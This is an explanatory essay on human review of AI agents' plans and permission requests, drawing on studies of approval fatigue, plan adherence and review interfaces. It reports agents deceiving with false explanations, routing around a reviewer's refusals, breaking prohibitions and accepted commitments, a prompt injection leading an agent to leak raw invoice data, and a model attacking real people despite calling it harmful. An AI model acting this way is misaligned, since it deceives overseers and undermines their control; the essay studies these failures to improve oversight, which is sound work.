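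Whether an explanation is worth reading depends mostly on how often plans are harmful. The earlier calculation assumed that one plan in fifty is harmful and that each harmful plan causes a $50,000 loss. On those figures, spending another fifteen minutes on an explanation, at a cost of $20, would pay for itself if it raised the catch rate from 60% to 62%. If only one plan in 10,000 is harmful, even an explanation that let the engineer catch every harmful plan would save an average of $2 per plan. So the objection is persuasive for routine work but weak for risky, irreversible steps. It is also weaker when the explanation points to something the engineer can check quickly, such as a price list, than when the explanation is a page of argument.

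### False explanations

Model reconciliation requires every correction to agree with the agent's own model. Without that rule, the search may find a shorter explanation that is false. The storage agent needs two true statements to justify archive C, but the single false statement "company policy requires archive C" would also justify it. That statement would make C the only acceptable choice in the engineer's corrected model, so the engineer would have no reason to ask about prices.

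*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives a similar example from a rescue team. A robot takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages, and to explain this truthfully it would have to list them all. It could satisfy its teammate at once by saying that one particular door is blocked, even though that door is clear. A robot could do this without a hostile goal if its designer rewarded short explanations and forgot to require true ones. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) mentions a personal assistant that could tell its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

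Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people whether misleading a teammate in such situations was acceptable, and opinion was split. About 60% approved of the false explanation when a human gave it to a robot, and support for telling it to a human disappeared once participants learned the teammate would find out. The survey did not test whether anyone would believe such lies.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested belief more directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using explanations written by language models. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person judged eight answers.

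| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants who read an argument for a wrong answer accepted it 58% of the time, about four percentage points more than those given no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues also conclude that written reasoning and summaries can hinder people in spotting errors, but people who saw them accepted no more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer. Approvers still have little reason for comfort, because even the best group accepted nearly half the wrong answers. These results may not apply to plans, however,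 because the participants judged exam problems, and an engineer knows more about their own storage than the participants knew about those problems.

Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided case helpful 83% of the time and the full written reasoning helpful 56.5% of the time. But a different model had written the one-sided case afterwards, without using the first model's reasoning. A reader's feeling of understanding an agent is therefore poor evidence that the explanation describes what the agent did.

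An engineer can ask for the case against a plan as well as the case for it, which gave the best results in this experiment. It is safer still to check the explanation's important claims against sources the agent cannot edit. The engineer can look up archive A's prices in a minute, and can ask whoever sets company policy whether it requires archive C. If the agent says that the old backups contain nothing unique, comparing them with the live database could take days, but the missing customer records depend on that claim.

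## Do people catch bad plans when an agent shows them?

An operator can stop a harmful plan only if they notice what is wrong with it. The earlier calculation used an invented figure, a 60% chance that the reviewing engineer would notice a harm visible in the plan. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the real chance, which seems to depend heavily on what people see alongside the agent's proposal.

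### Plan mode

Claude Code has a plan mode, which stops the agent from changing anything until the developer accepts its plan. Codex and Cursor, two other coding agents, have similar modes. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for a new element on a web page. The agent reads related files to find where the element belongs, studies how similar elements work, and runs commands to trace how data reaches the page. It then drafts a plan that lists the files it would change and describes the changes. The developer can ask for revisions in the chat or, in some tools, edit the plan directly.

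A plan serves as both a proposal for the developer and a detailed prompt for the agent. The agent needs every edit and command, whereas the developer mainly needs to know what could be wrong. Most plans are one long text that doesn't mark the parts that deserve attention. Some products, including GitHub's Spec Kit and Kiro, divide the work into a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and the developer reviews each one before the agent writes the next.

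Developers often skip plan mode. Felder and colleagues recruited 16 regular users of coding agents for an experiment, and only eight used plan mode often or always, while six used it rarely or never. Other developers said in interviews that they sent small changes straight to the agent and reserved planning for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. That seems sensible, provided they can tell beforehand which changes are small.

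### Plausible plans

The largest of these experiments used everyday tasks instead of code. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work through six tasks with an agent in a simulation. The agent's first plan was flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent ran it. About half, chosen independently of the first group, could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent proposed it. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

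The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plan. The last column gives the agent's success rate when nobody supervised its actions either.

| Task | Agent's plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | correct | 96% | 95% |
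| Booking flights | correct | 85% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted the flawed plans and the correct plans 87% of the time each, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was sound.

People could be scored as wrong even when they judged the outcome correctly. The plan for the credit card payment counted as flawed but usually worked, so people who trusted it were often right about the outcome. The trip plan was correct, but the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because its plan failed every time and 84% of people trusted it.

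That plan put both exchanges into a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out. Someone comparing the plan with the request would find nothing missing. To catch the flaw, they had to remember this limit, which the tutorial had explained. He et al. attribute the misplaced trust to this kind of plausibility, since every plan had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the user's request. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

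Better plans led to better results. Across all groups, the agent succeeded with 1.8% of the poorest plans, 59% of the middling ones and 67% of the best. Spotting a poor plan was therefore valuable, but letting people edit the plans did not reliably improve results. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it also damaged correct plans, and the alarm task fell from 89–95% correct to 75–82%. The earlier calculation included reviewers who reject good plans, but not reviewers who make good plans worse and then accept them.

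Checking each action as the agent proposed it helped on the Japan trip task, raising the success rate from at most 6% to 22% or 23%. The plan for that task contained no mistakes. The agent made its error later, when it picked an itinerary, and some of the people who saw that choice corrected it.

People who took part in planning were less confident in the plans and found the work more demanding, but they were no better at judging which plans to trust.

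These results come from GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards, and from people whose only stake was a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. An engineer would probably read more carefully when the plan involved their own company's data. A current model would also make fewer mistakes like the one in the currency plan. But its plans would seem at least as plausible, and a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to keep looking.

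*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by a different team, asked 13 people at an American research lab to correct plans that might contain errors and then obtain the right answer. Each plan appeared as a diagram of subtasks for several specialised agents. For half the questions, participants could only edit the diagram by hand or comment on the whole plan. For the other half, they could also comment on a selected part and have the system merge or split steps. The extra tools saved effort, but participants produced slightly better plans without them.

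The 13 participants were sceptical at first, rating their trust in language models' answers at 3.6 out of 7 and their habit of checking them at 5.3. Over sessions of 70 to 171 minutes, they went from checking intermediate results carefully to accepting results that looked plausible. Both fatigue and trust grew during that time, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the change. Either would be a problem for an engineer with many plans to review.

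### How developers read plans at work

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans they see at work. Six described skimming plans, capping the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One would read at most a page. Another said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

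Skimming a plan is sometimes reasonable. People often accepted a plan they only half understood because they could undo the work or meant to inspect it afterwards. One person spent less than five minutes on a plan, then checked the resulting code line by line. Checking afterwards suits code better than actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting backups. Even with code, skimming the plan can lose more time than it saves. One interviewee estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

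The interviewees also tended to check whether the agent had understood the request more often than whether its proposal would work. The currency plan would have passed a check of whether the agent had understood the request. One developer described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation. Another said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer could not discover these restrictions by reading a well-written plan, just as they could not discover that records were missing from the storage company's live database.

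Skimming a plan matters more when nobody looks again later. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put real effort into planning. They questioned the agent about its design choices, broke large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the hardest part of the code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. But they rarely watched the agent while it worked.

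Several developers then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and judged the finished work partly by how good the plan looked. One said of the agent's work after planning, "I don't care what it does in between". Developers who work this way have fewer later chances to catch a flaw they missed in the plan. Most developers in the study gave their agents small tasks, which limited the damage a missed flaw could do, and many also relied on automated tests. At least one read every line of the code. The sample is too small and too concentrated in one company to show how common each habit is.

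### Permission requests

Coding agents also ask for approval as they work, usually before they run a command or change a file. In principle these requests are easier to judge than a plan, because each concerns one action the agent is about to take. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners about these requests, followed by a survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

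| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve them by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

People could pick more than one answer and were describing their own behavior, so the share who read carefully is probably too high. The last two rows are still encouraging, because people report paying attention roughly where the harm would be irreversible. A request to delete old backups, for example, should get a closer look than one to list them.

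Catching a bad plan depends on the request looking dangerous and on the reviewer still paying attention. Salerno and colleagues heard several accounts of how that attention declines, which researchers call approval fatigue. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a fast assistant. A third approved requests without much thought when hurrying to deliver.

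One interviewee, a developer, refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Rejecting an action does not necessarily keep the agent from pursuing the same idea by other means, so even an attentive reviewer may prevent less than they think.

### What an approval rate shows

HULA is a coding agent that requires a person to accept its plan. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated in deployment. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite. The two rates measure different things, since a plan may cover a whole feature while a prompt may cover a single harmless command.

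Neither rate shows that people are careless. If nearly everything an agent proposes is acceptable, a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything. The engineer in the earlier calculation, who stopped 12 of the 20 harmful plans in every 1,000, would approve 93.9% of all plans. Here is how other reviewers would compare:

| Reviewer | Plans approved out of 1,000 | Harmful plans stopped out of 20 |
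|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 980 | 20 |
| Catches 60% of harmful plans, rejects 5% of good ones | 939 | 12 |
| Rejects 61 plans at random | 939 | about 1 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, but one is ten times as useful as the other. The perfect reviewer approves more plans than either. A low approval rate would be just as hard to interpret, because the 18% of HULA's plans that engineers didn't approve may have been dangerous, badly written or not what they wanted.

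Trends over time are ambiguous too. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that people who see more code changes written by agents approve more of them and comment on fewer lines. Reviewers may be getting careless, the agents may be getting better, or both. Salerno and colleagues warn that this uncertainty matters for permission systems that learn from past decisions what to allow automatically. If such a system treats an approval given out of fatigue as a preference, it will approve similar actions without asking.

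Measuring reviewers' attention requires knowing which proposals were bad. In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. A company could run a similar check by occasionally slipping a plan with a known flaw into the queue and counting how many reviewers let it through. This would directly estimate how often reviewers catch bad plans, which an approval rate cannot do.

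### Structured plans and confidence

If people skim long plans, a better layout might direct their attention to what matters. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an add-on for a code editor, to try this. It has the agent write its plan in a fixed format that starts with the scope of the work and any sources the agent could not reach. A label on each assumption shows whether the agent found evidence for it in the code, took it from an outside source, will test it later or has no support for it. Important decisions appear with the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with criteria for success, and details that only the agent needs are collapsed.

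The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion. Waypoint treats assumptions as accepted unless the developer rejects them, because Felder and colleagues feared that requiring many confirmations in a row would bring back the habit of pressing Enter.

In the storage case, the most useful line in such a plan would be "Assumption: the live database contains every customer record. Evidence: none." The engineer also believes the database is complete, but seeing this listed as an assumption without evidence might prompt them to check. The agent would include the line only if it recognised that its plan relied on the assumption. Waypoint has the agent reread its finished plan to look for unstated assumptions, but nobody has yet measured how many it finds.

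Each of the 16 developers in the experiment planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Both features were for Karakeep, an open-source program for saving bookmarks that none of them had worked on. One let users restore deleted bookmarks and the other let them arrange lists by hand. The developers decided when each plan was ready.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
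|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests, questions and other comments | 83 | 54 |
| – about tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| – about what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| – about how the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| Sense of control, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |

The times include both the developer's reading and the agent's work on revisions. Both conditions had 21 revision rounds, so the developers fitted more into each round with Waypoint. Fewer of their comments were about making the plan readable, and more were about its substance. This is good evidence that layout affects what people discuss. Review was still patchy, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer raised nothing.

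After each session, the developers answered three quiz questions from memory. They did not score significantly better with Waypoint, and their ratings of how well they understood the plan they had just finished did not differ significantly either. In a direct comparison, however, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

The quiz is weak evidence that understanding stayed the same. Two of its three questions were about the unfamiliar code and only one was about the plan, and with 16 people it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, the developers were more willing to go ahead, but the quiz measured no gain in what they knew.

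That readiness may still have been justified. Someone who adds a test to a plan has good reason to feel safer, even if they understand the code no better, because the test may catch a mistake later. The agents carried out most of the requests that made it into the Waypoint plans. Felder and colleagues call this "justified delegation", meaning a person authorises a proposal because of its stated terms and evidence rather than general trust in the agent.

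The experiment can't show whether the extra confidence was of this kind, because nobody planted a flaw for the developers to find. A display that made people readier to accept any plan, good or bad, would have produced the same ratings. The plans may also have had few flaws to catch. Agents later built all 32 planned features, and every one passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 versions that agents built with no plan.

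On the earlier figures, Waypoint's extra 9.8 minutes would cover their cost if they raised the catch rate from 60% to a little over 61%, which seems easily achievable. But if the extra confidence lowered the catch rate to 55%, the company would lose $50 per plan on top of the cost of the engineer's time.

### Showing what a series of actions adds up to

An agent's actions may each look harmless to a reviewer but together do something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in one supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary,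 so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

The same thing could happen with storage. On Monday the agent copies the old backups to an archive, on Tuesday it sets the archive to erase files after seven days, and on Wednesday it asks to delete the originals. An engineer who saw only Wednesday's request, with a note that copies exist, would probably approve it.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one interface to make 12 decisions, six of which involved a violation, for a total of 960 decisions across the study. The first interface described the action briefly, as ordinary approval prompts do. The second added the exact details of the command. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier events in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the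 third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect above the buttons. In the auditor case, reviewers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them. They then had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Difference | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
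| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 points | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the approval rates for safe and unsafe requests is the best measure of whether reviewers could tell them apart. In the test by He and colleagues, the difference was zero because people trusted good and bad plans equally often. In this study, it grew with each step. Reviewers with the fullest display were also slightly more likely to reject safe requests, but that accounts for only a small part of the fall in unsafe approvals.

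Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in the full log instead of a short description, which cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Stating the consequence cut them by a further 8.3 points, but this gain is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The time saving of about five seconds per decision is somewhat more certain.

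The summary did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several intermediate steps. They approved seven of 30 such requests with the summary and seven of 30 without it. The samples are small, but the likely explanation is that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through four files.

Half the requests in the experiment were bad, and the volunteers were presumably alert to that. They still approved more than half the bad ones when they saw only a short description. In ordinary work, where a bad request might turn up once a month, people would probably do worse with all of these displays. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers from social media, and none were professionals with their own data at risk.

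The researchers also made sure that the summaries were correct. In practice, software would have to write them by tracking which files came from which. In a separate test, that software recognised 107 of 120 violations. Nobody has yet tested what reviewers do when a confidently worded summary is wrong. The software can also track only the events it records, so it would connect Monday's copying with Tuesday's seven-day limit but miss last spring's deletion of customer records.

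### Better detection or only more confidence

People catch more bad requests when they can see their own original instruction, the exact action and the events that led to it. These simple features have the best evidence behind them. A correct statement of the combined consequences probably helps a little more. This fits earlier transparency experiments, in which people judged an agent's recommendations better once they saw its reasoning and the likely outcome. Seeing each action as it comes up can expose mistakes that weren't in the plan, though He and colleagues found a clear benefit only in the trip to Japan task.

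Presenting a plan as a tidy sequence of steps has no such support, and it made flawed plans as convincing as sound ones. Extra editing tools made revision less tiring but didn't improve the plans. Waypoint's labels and criteria have partial support. They led developers to ask for more tests and to correct more of the required behaviour, but the only measured effects on the developers themselves were on how they felt about the plan.

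Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a new display of agents' work helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong, so the overall result may be worse than the faster detection suggests. In Hossain and colleagues' own experiment, reviewers' stated confidence matched their accuracy better as the display improved. The researchers in both studies could measure this because they knew the right answers. A developer who buys a review tool because its users feel more in control can't tell which result they are getting.

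## Do agents carry out the plans they show?

An agent may still carry out a step that a reviewer has removed from its plan. Suppose the engineer removes "delete every backup more than ninety days old" from the storage agent's plan and accepts the other three steps. The agent could still delete the backups. If the plan were written as a program, removing the step would guarantee that it did not run, but most agents only read their plan as text in a long prompt.

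An agent that never departed from its plan would also be dangerous. If it planned to copy a file and then delete the original, it would delete the original even after finding that the copy was damaged.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in the 1980s that plans are resources for action but don't determine it. In Suchman's best-known example, a canoeist above some rapids plans to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once in the water steers by the current. The plan still helps the canoeist start from a good position. Felder and colleagues apply this view to coding agents and conclude that people should read an accepted plan alongside a record of what the agent did.

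The canoeist, however, is free to abandon the plan because it was their own. The engineer accepted the storage plan because of its particular steps, so some departures from those steps would remove the reason for accepting it.

### Measuring plan adherence

The largest study of plan adherence, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix real bugs from open-source projects. Developers had written a four-stage plan into the agent's standing instructions: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers ran four language models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations of the plan.

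Their adherence score combines three numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of planned stages that appear at least once. Order is the share that first appear in the right relative order. Fidelity is the number of planned stages divided by the number of different stages in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent does something unplanned. The score is

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

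Here is how the storage agent would score on a plan to copy, verify and delete:

| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, verifies, deletes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the same, then compresses some logs | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Copies and deletes without verifying | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Copies 1,400 backups, verifies one, deletes them all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

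The score gives full marks to the most reckless run and takes marks off for harmless extra work. It suits the study, which set out to compare how models go about a job, but an operator would need a score that gives more weight to the steps that matter.

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the stages in order but added work of its own. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped stages and added almost nothing. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, including the DeepSeek models, which had followed it least.

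Agents generally did worse with a plan that was missing a stage than with no plan. Some of this harm had little to do with strategy. Given one shortened plan, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool requests in the wrong format on 349 bugs. Models also ignored questionable changes to the plan. When the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first. Liu and colleagues recommend using adherence to the plan as a warning signal and advise against training agents to maximise it.

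A plan that the agent writes for itself might bind it better, but Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found that it often does not. Their agents declared one of four planning methods and then wrote a plan:

- a predefined plan, fixed at the start,
- a sequential plan, which the agent revises after each step,
- a hierarchical plan, divided into subgoals, or
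- a search, which tries several candidate plans and keeps the best result.

An ordinary agent loop then received the plan as text. A run counted as faithful only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, though it could do other things in between. Across three models and four sets of tasks, between 12% and 68% of runs passed. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B:

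| Tasks | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 24% | 67% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 36% | 62% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42% | 66% | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| Fixing software bugs | 24% | 48% | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |

Much of the decline with length would occur even if agents were equally reliable at every step. An agent with a 75% chance of carrying out each step would complete 42% of three-step plans in full and only 6% of ten-step plans, which is close to the bug-fixing results. So the table doesn't show that agents get worse as they go along, but an operator who approves a ten-step plan should still expect the agent to skip at least one step or do it out of order.

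Oota and colleagues also built software that runs each planning method in its own way, so that the declared structure controls the order of work. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household chores and from 36% to 44% on the software bugs. Search, which tries several plans and keeps the best result, worked best on the chores, where the gain was larger. An agent can discard failed attempts in a simulated kitchen, but not when an attempt does something irreversible, such as deleting the wrong backup.

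### How much a plan changes what an agent does

An agent can match its plan without being guided by it. For example, it may read a customer's oldest order first, as planned, when it would have done so without the plan. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, used 160 customer-service and office tasks to distinguish following a plan from merely matching it. At some point in each task, the agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information, A or B, and the order did not affect any business record. They gave the agent a plan that put A first, a nearly identical plan that put B first, or no plan.

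On the retail tasks, the plan almost completely determined which option GPT-5.6 Luna chose. The model chose A in 90.9% of runs with the A plan and 0.3% with the B plan. It already tended to choose A, doing so in 84.9% of runs with no plan, so comparing only the A plan with no plan would make the plan's effect look small.

That tendency could be quite arbitrary. In a further experiment, when agents had no plan, reversing the order of the customer's account list cut the share of runs that started with A by 63 to 98 percentage points. Agents with a plan followed its priority almost every time, with the list in either order.

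These agents look far more obedient than those in the study by Oota and colleagues, probably because they had an easier job. They had to follow one clear priority, which stayed in view, at a single choice where neither option had a downside. Following a priority also did not reliably help them finish the whole task. Operators could still adapt this design to test their own agents. The engineer could change one line of the storage plan, run both versions on a copy of the data, and see whether the agent's actions change too.

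### What happened to accepted commitments

In Felder and colleagues' Waypoint experiment, 16 developers each accepted one Waypoint plan and one ordinary plan, and agents then carried out all 32 without human help. The researchers checked the finished software for 51 commitments that the developers had added to the plans, such as a required behaviour, a test or a way of writing the code.

| Plan | Commitments | Kept | Broken |
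|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 33 | 31 (94%) | 2 |
| Ordinary plan mode | 18 | 11 (61%) | 7 |
| Total | 51 | 42 (82%) | 9 |

One broken commitment concerned the feature that lets users restore deleted bookmarks. Deleted bookmarks have to stay in the database but disappear from view, and the program read bookmarks from the database in 83 places. The developer did not want the agent to change each place separately, so the accepted plan began with a shared module that would fetch bookmarks for the whole program and leave out the deleted ones.

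The agent wrote the module but connected it to only one of the places that needed the rule. It added the rule by hand everywhere else, across 34 files. The feature worked and passed every behavioural test. But the next developer who wants to change the rule will have to find every copy, which is what the first developer had tried to prevent. Anyone who checked only whether the module existed would have thought the agent had followed its instructions.

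The gap between 94% and 61% is large, but the layout of the plan may not explain all of it. The two groups contained different kinds of commitments, and Waypoint also gives the agent instructions to verify its work as it goes. The exact percentages are also uncertain because they are based on 51 commitments from 13 people.

Even so, broken commitments could greatly reduce the value of a review. In the earlier calculation, the engineer stopped 12 of every 20 harmful plans, and each harm cost $50,000. Suppose the engineer does this by adding a prohibition and letting the rest of the plan go ahead. If the agent breaks these prohibitions as often as agents broke the commitments in ordinary plans, nearly five of the 12 harms still happen, at a cost of about $233,000. If it breaks them at the Waypoint rate, the cost is about $36,000. Agents may keep a simple prohibition more reliably than a promise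 to restructure code, though SaaStr's agent broke a prohibition it had been given eleven times.

### Why agents depart from their plans

An agent may depart from its plan because it loses or overlooks earlier information. Summer Yue's agent began deleting emails after its harness compressed the conversation and dropped her instruction. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, general-purpose summaries drop details that later steps need. Models also use information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long prompt than when it is at either end. In the bug-fixing study, repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs.

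In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tried to measure how quickly a plan loses its influence. They had a model write a plan for a simulated chore, then replayed the same history without the exchange about the plan and compared the model's activations in the two versions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference shrank about fourfold between the first action after the plan and the second. Mehta and Datta caution against reading this as fast forgetting, because the first action already reflects the plan and appears in both histories. The plan may therefore keep influencing the agent through the record of what it did. In another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

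In a separate test, Llama completed 57% of its tasks with the full history and 22% when the harness kept only the standing instructions and the last four messages. Keeping the plan as well didn't help, and Llama completed 21%. An agent that has its plan but no record of its work probably can't tell which steps it has finished. For example, if the plan says to delete the backups it has verified, the agent may not know which ones those are.

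An agent has a better reason to depart from its plan when it learns something new. In the study by Liu and colleagues, there were a few bugs that each model consistently fixed only when it had no plan. When it had a plan, it followed the instruction to write a test that reproduced the bug, but it wrote the test incorrectly and then kept changing the code to pass it. A person would have wanted it to abandon the test.

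Websites produce many such surprises. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) describes a test in which a model checked whether the agent had achieved each subgoal and, if not, let it revise its plan once. This substantially improved success, but a revised plan may lose something the user cares about. When agents wrote their plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, the share of human-written steps missing from them rose from 2% to 15% after replanning. Some of those steps may already have been complete, and the share did not rise in this way when agents wrote their plans in ordinary prose.

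A plan can also be too vague to constrain what the agent does. Aghzal and colleagues count it as a partial match when a person's plan is to select the first item and the model's is to select an item. An agent can follow the model's plan exactly and still buy the wrong thing. Vague plans are also easier to follow, so an agent can get a higher adherence score by writing vaguer plans. But a plan can be too detailed as well, since one that assumes a particular button will fail on a page without it.

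The most worrying cause is a stated intention that does not control what the agent does. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published its investigation of a test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attacked people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often continued such an attack in simulations, even though it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

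The researchers paused the model and edited the summary of what it had done so far, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. When they then asked the model about the situation, it usually said, after about four additions, that attacking would be harmful and outside its task. When they instead let it carry on, it attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

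Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison showed a similar gap. The result depends partly on the question asked, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers simply asked whether the target was real. The seventh model may have held back partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested.

The experiment is indirect evidence about plans, because these models had not shown anyone a plan and then broken it. But a plan is also an answer to the question of what the agent will do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may work better when a model is answering direct questions than when it is in the middle of a long, difficult task, though they did not test this. If they are right, an agent could sincerely tell the engineer, however many times it was asked, that it would never delete a customer's only record, and then delete it.

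### Tying actions to the plan

The most direct remedy is to derive the agent's permissions from the plan. Felder and colleagues describe accepting a plan as permission for a bounded proposal, and a harness could enforce that boundary. If the accepted plan lists ten backups, the harness would let the agent copy and delete those ten and block any other deletion. This would work equally well whether the agent had forgotten the plan, reinterpreted it or never meant to follow it.

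Permissions can prevent extra actions but can't make the agent do what it leaves out. Of the seven commitments that agents broke under ordinary plans, six were for tests, final checks or staged delivery that never happened. The harness can deal with some omissions by making one permission depend on another step. For example, it can block the deletion of a backup until it has itself compared the copy with the original. A vague plan still produces broad permissions, and permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, as with the archive set to erase its files after seven days.

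Another remedy is to attach a check to each commitment. For the criteria in a Waypoint plan, the agent has to record the command it ran or the output it got. Of the 210 criteria in the 16 Waypoint plans, agents marked 161 complete, with evidence, and left the other 49 for a person to judge. Carrying out a plan this way took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 on average, compared with 15 minutes and $3.29 in the ordinary mode.

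That takes little effort, but the agent fills in the record itself, and agents still broke two commitments in those plans. In one case, the developer had asked for the server to decide the order of a list, and the plan ruled out setting it after the page had loaded, but the agent did so anyway. Whether a check catches a broken commitment also depends on its wording. In the bookmark case, "the shared module exists" would have passed, while "no other file reads bookmarks directly" would have failed. Felder and colleagues recommend that the record distinguish the agent's own account from an independent check.

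Software can also compare actions with the plan while the agent works. Simple rules can detect a missing or misplaced step, but detecting a change in a step's meaning is much harder. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find places where a program no longer did what its documentation described. They planted 500 such changes, all of which passed the program's existing tests. Even with a tool that organised the evidence, none of the eight models scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any of the three measures. The models also examined finished code, whereas protecting a backup requires making the comparison before the harness carries out the request.

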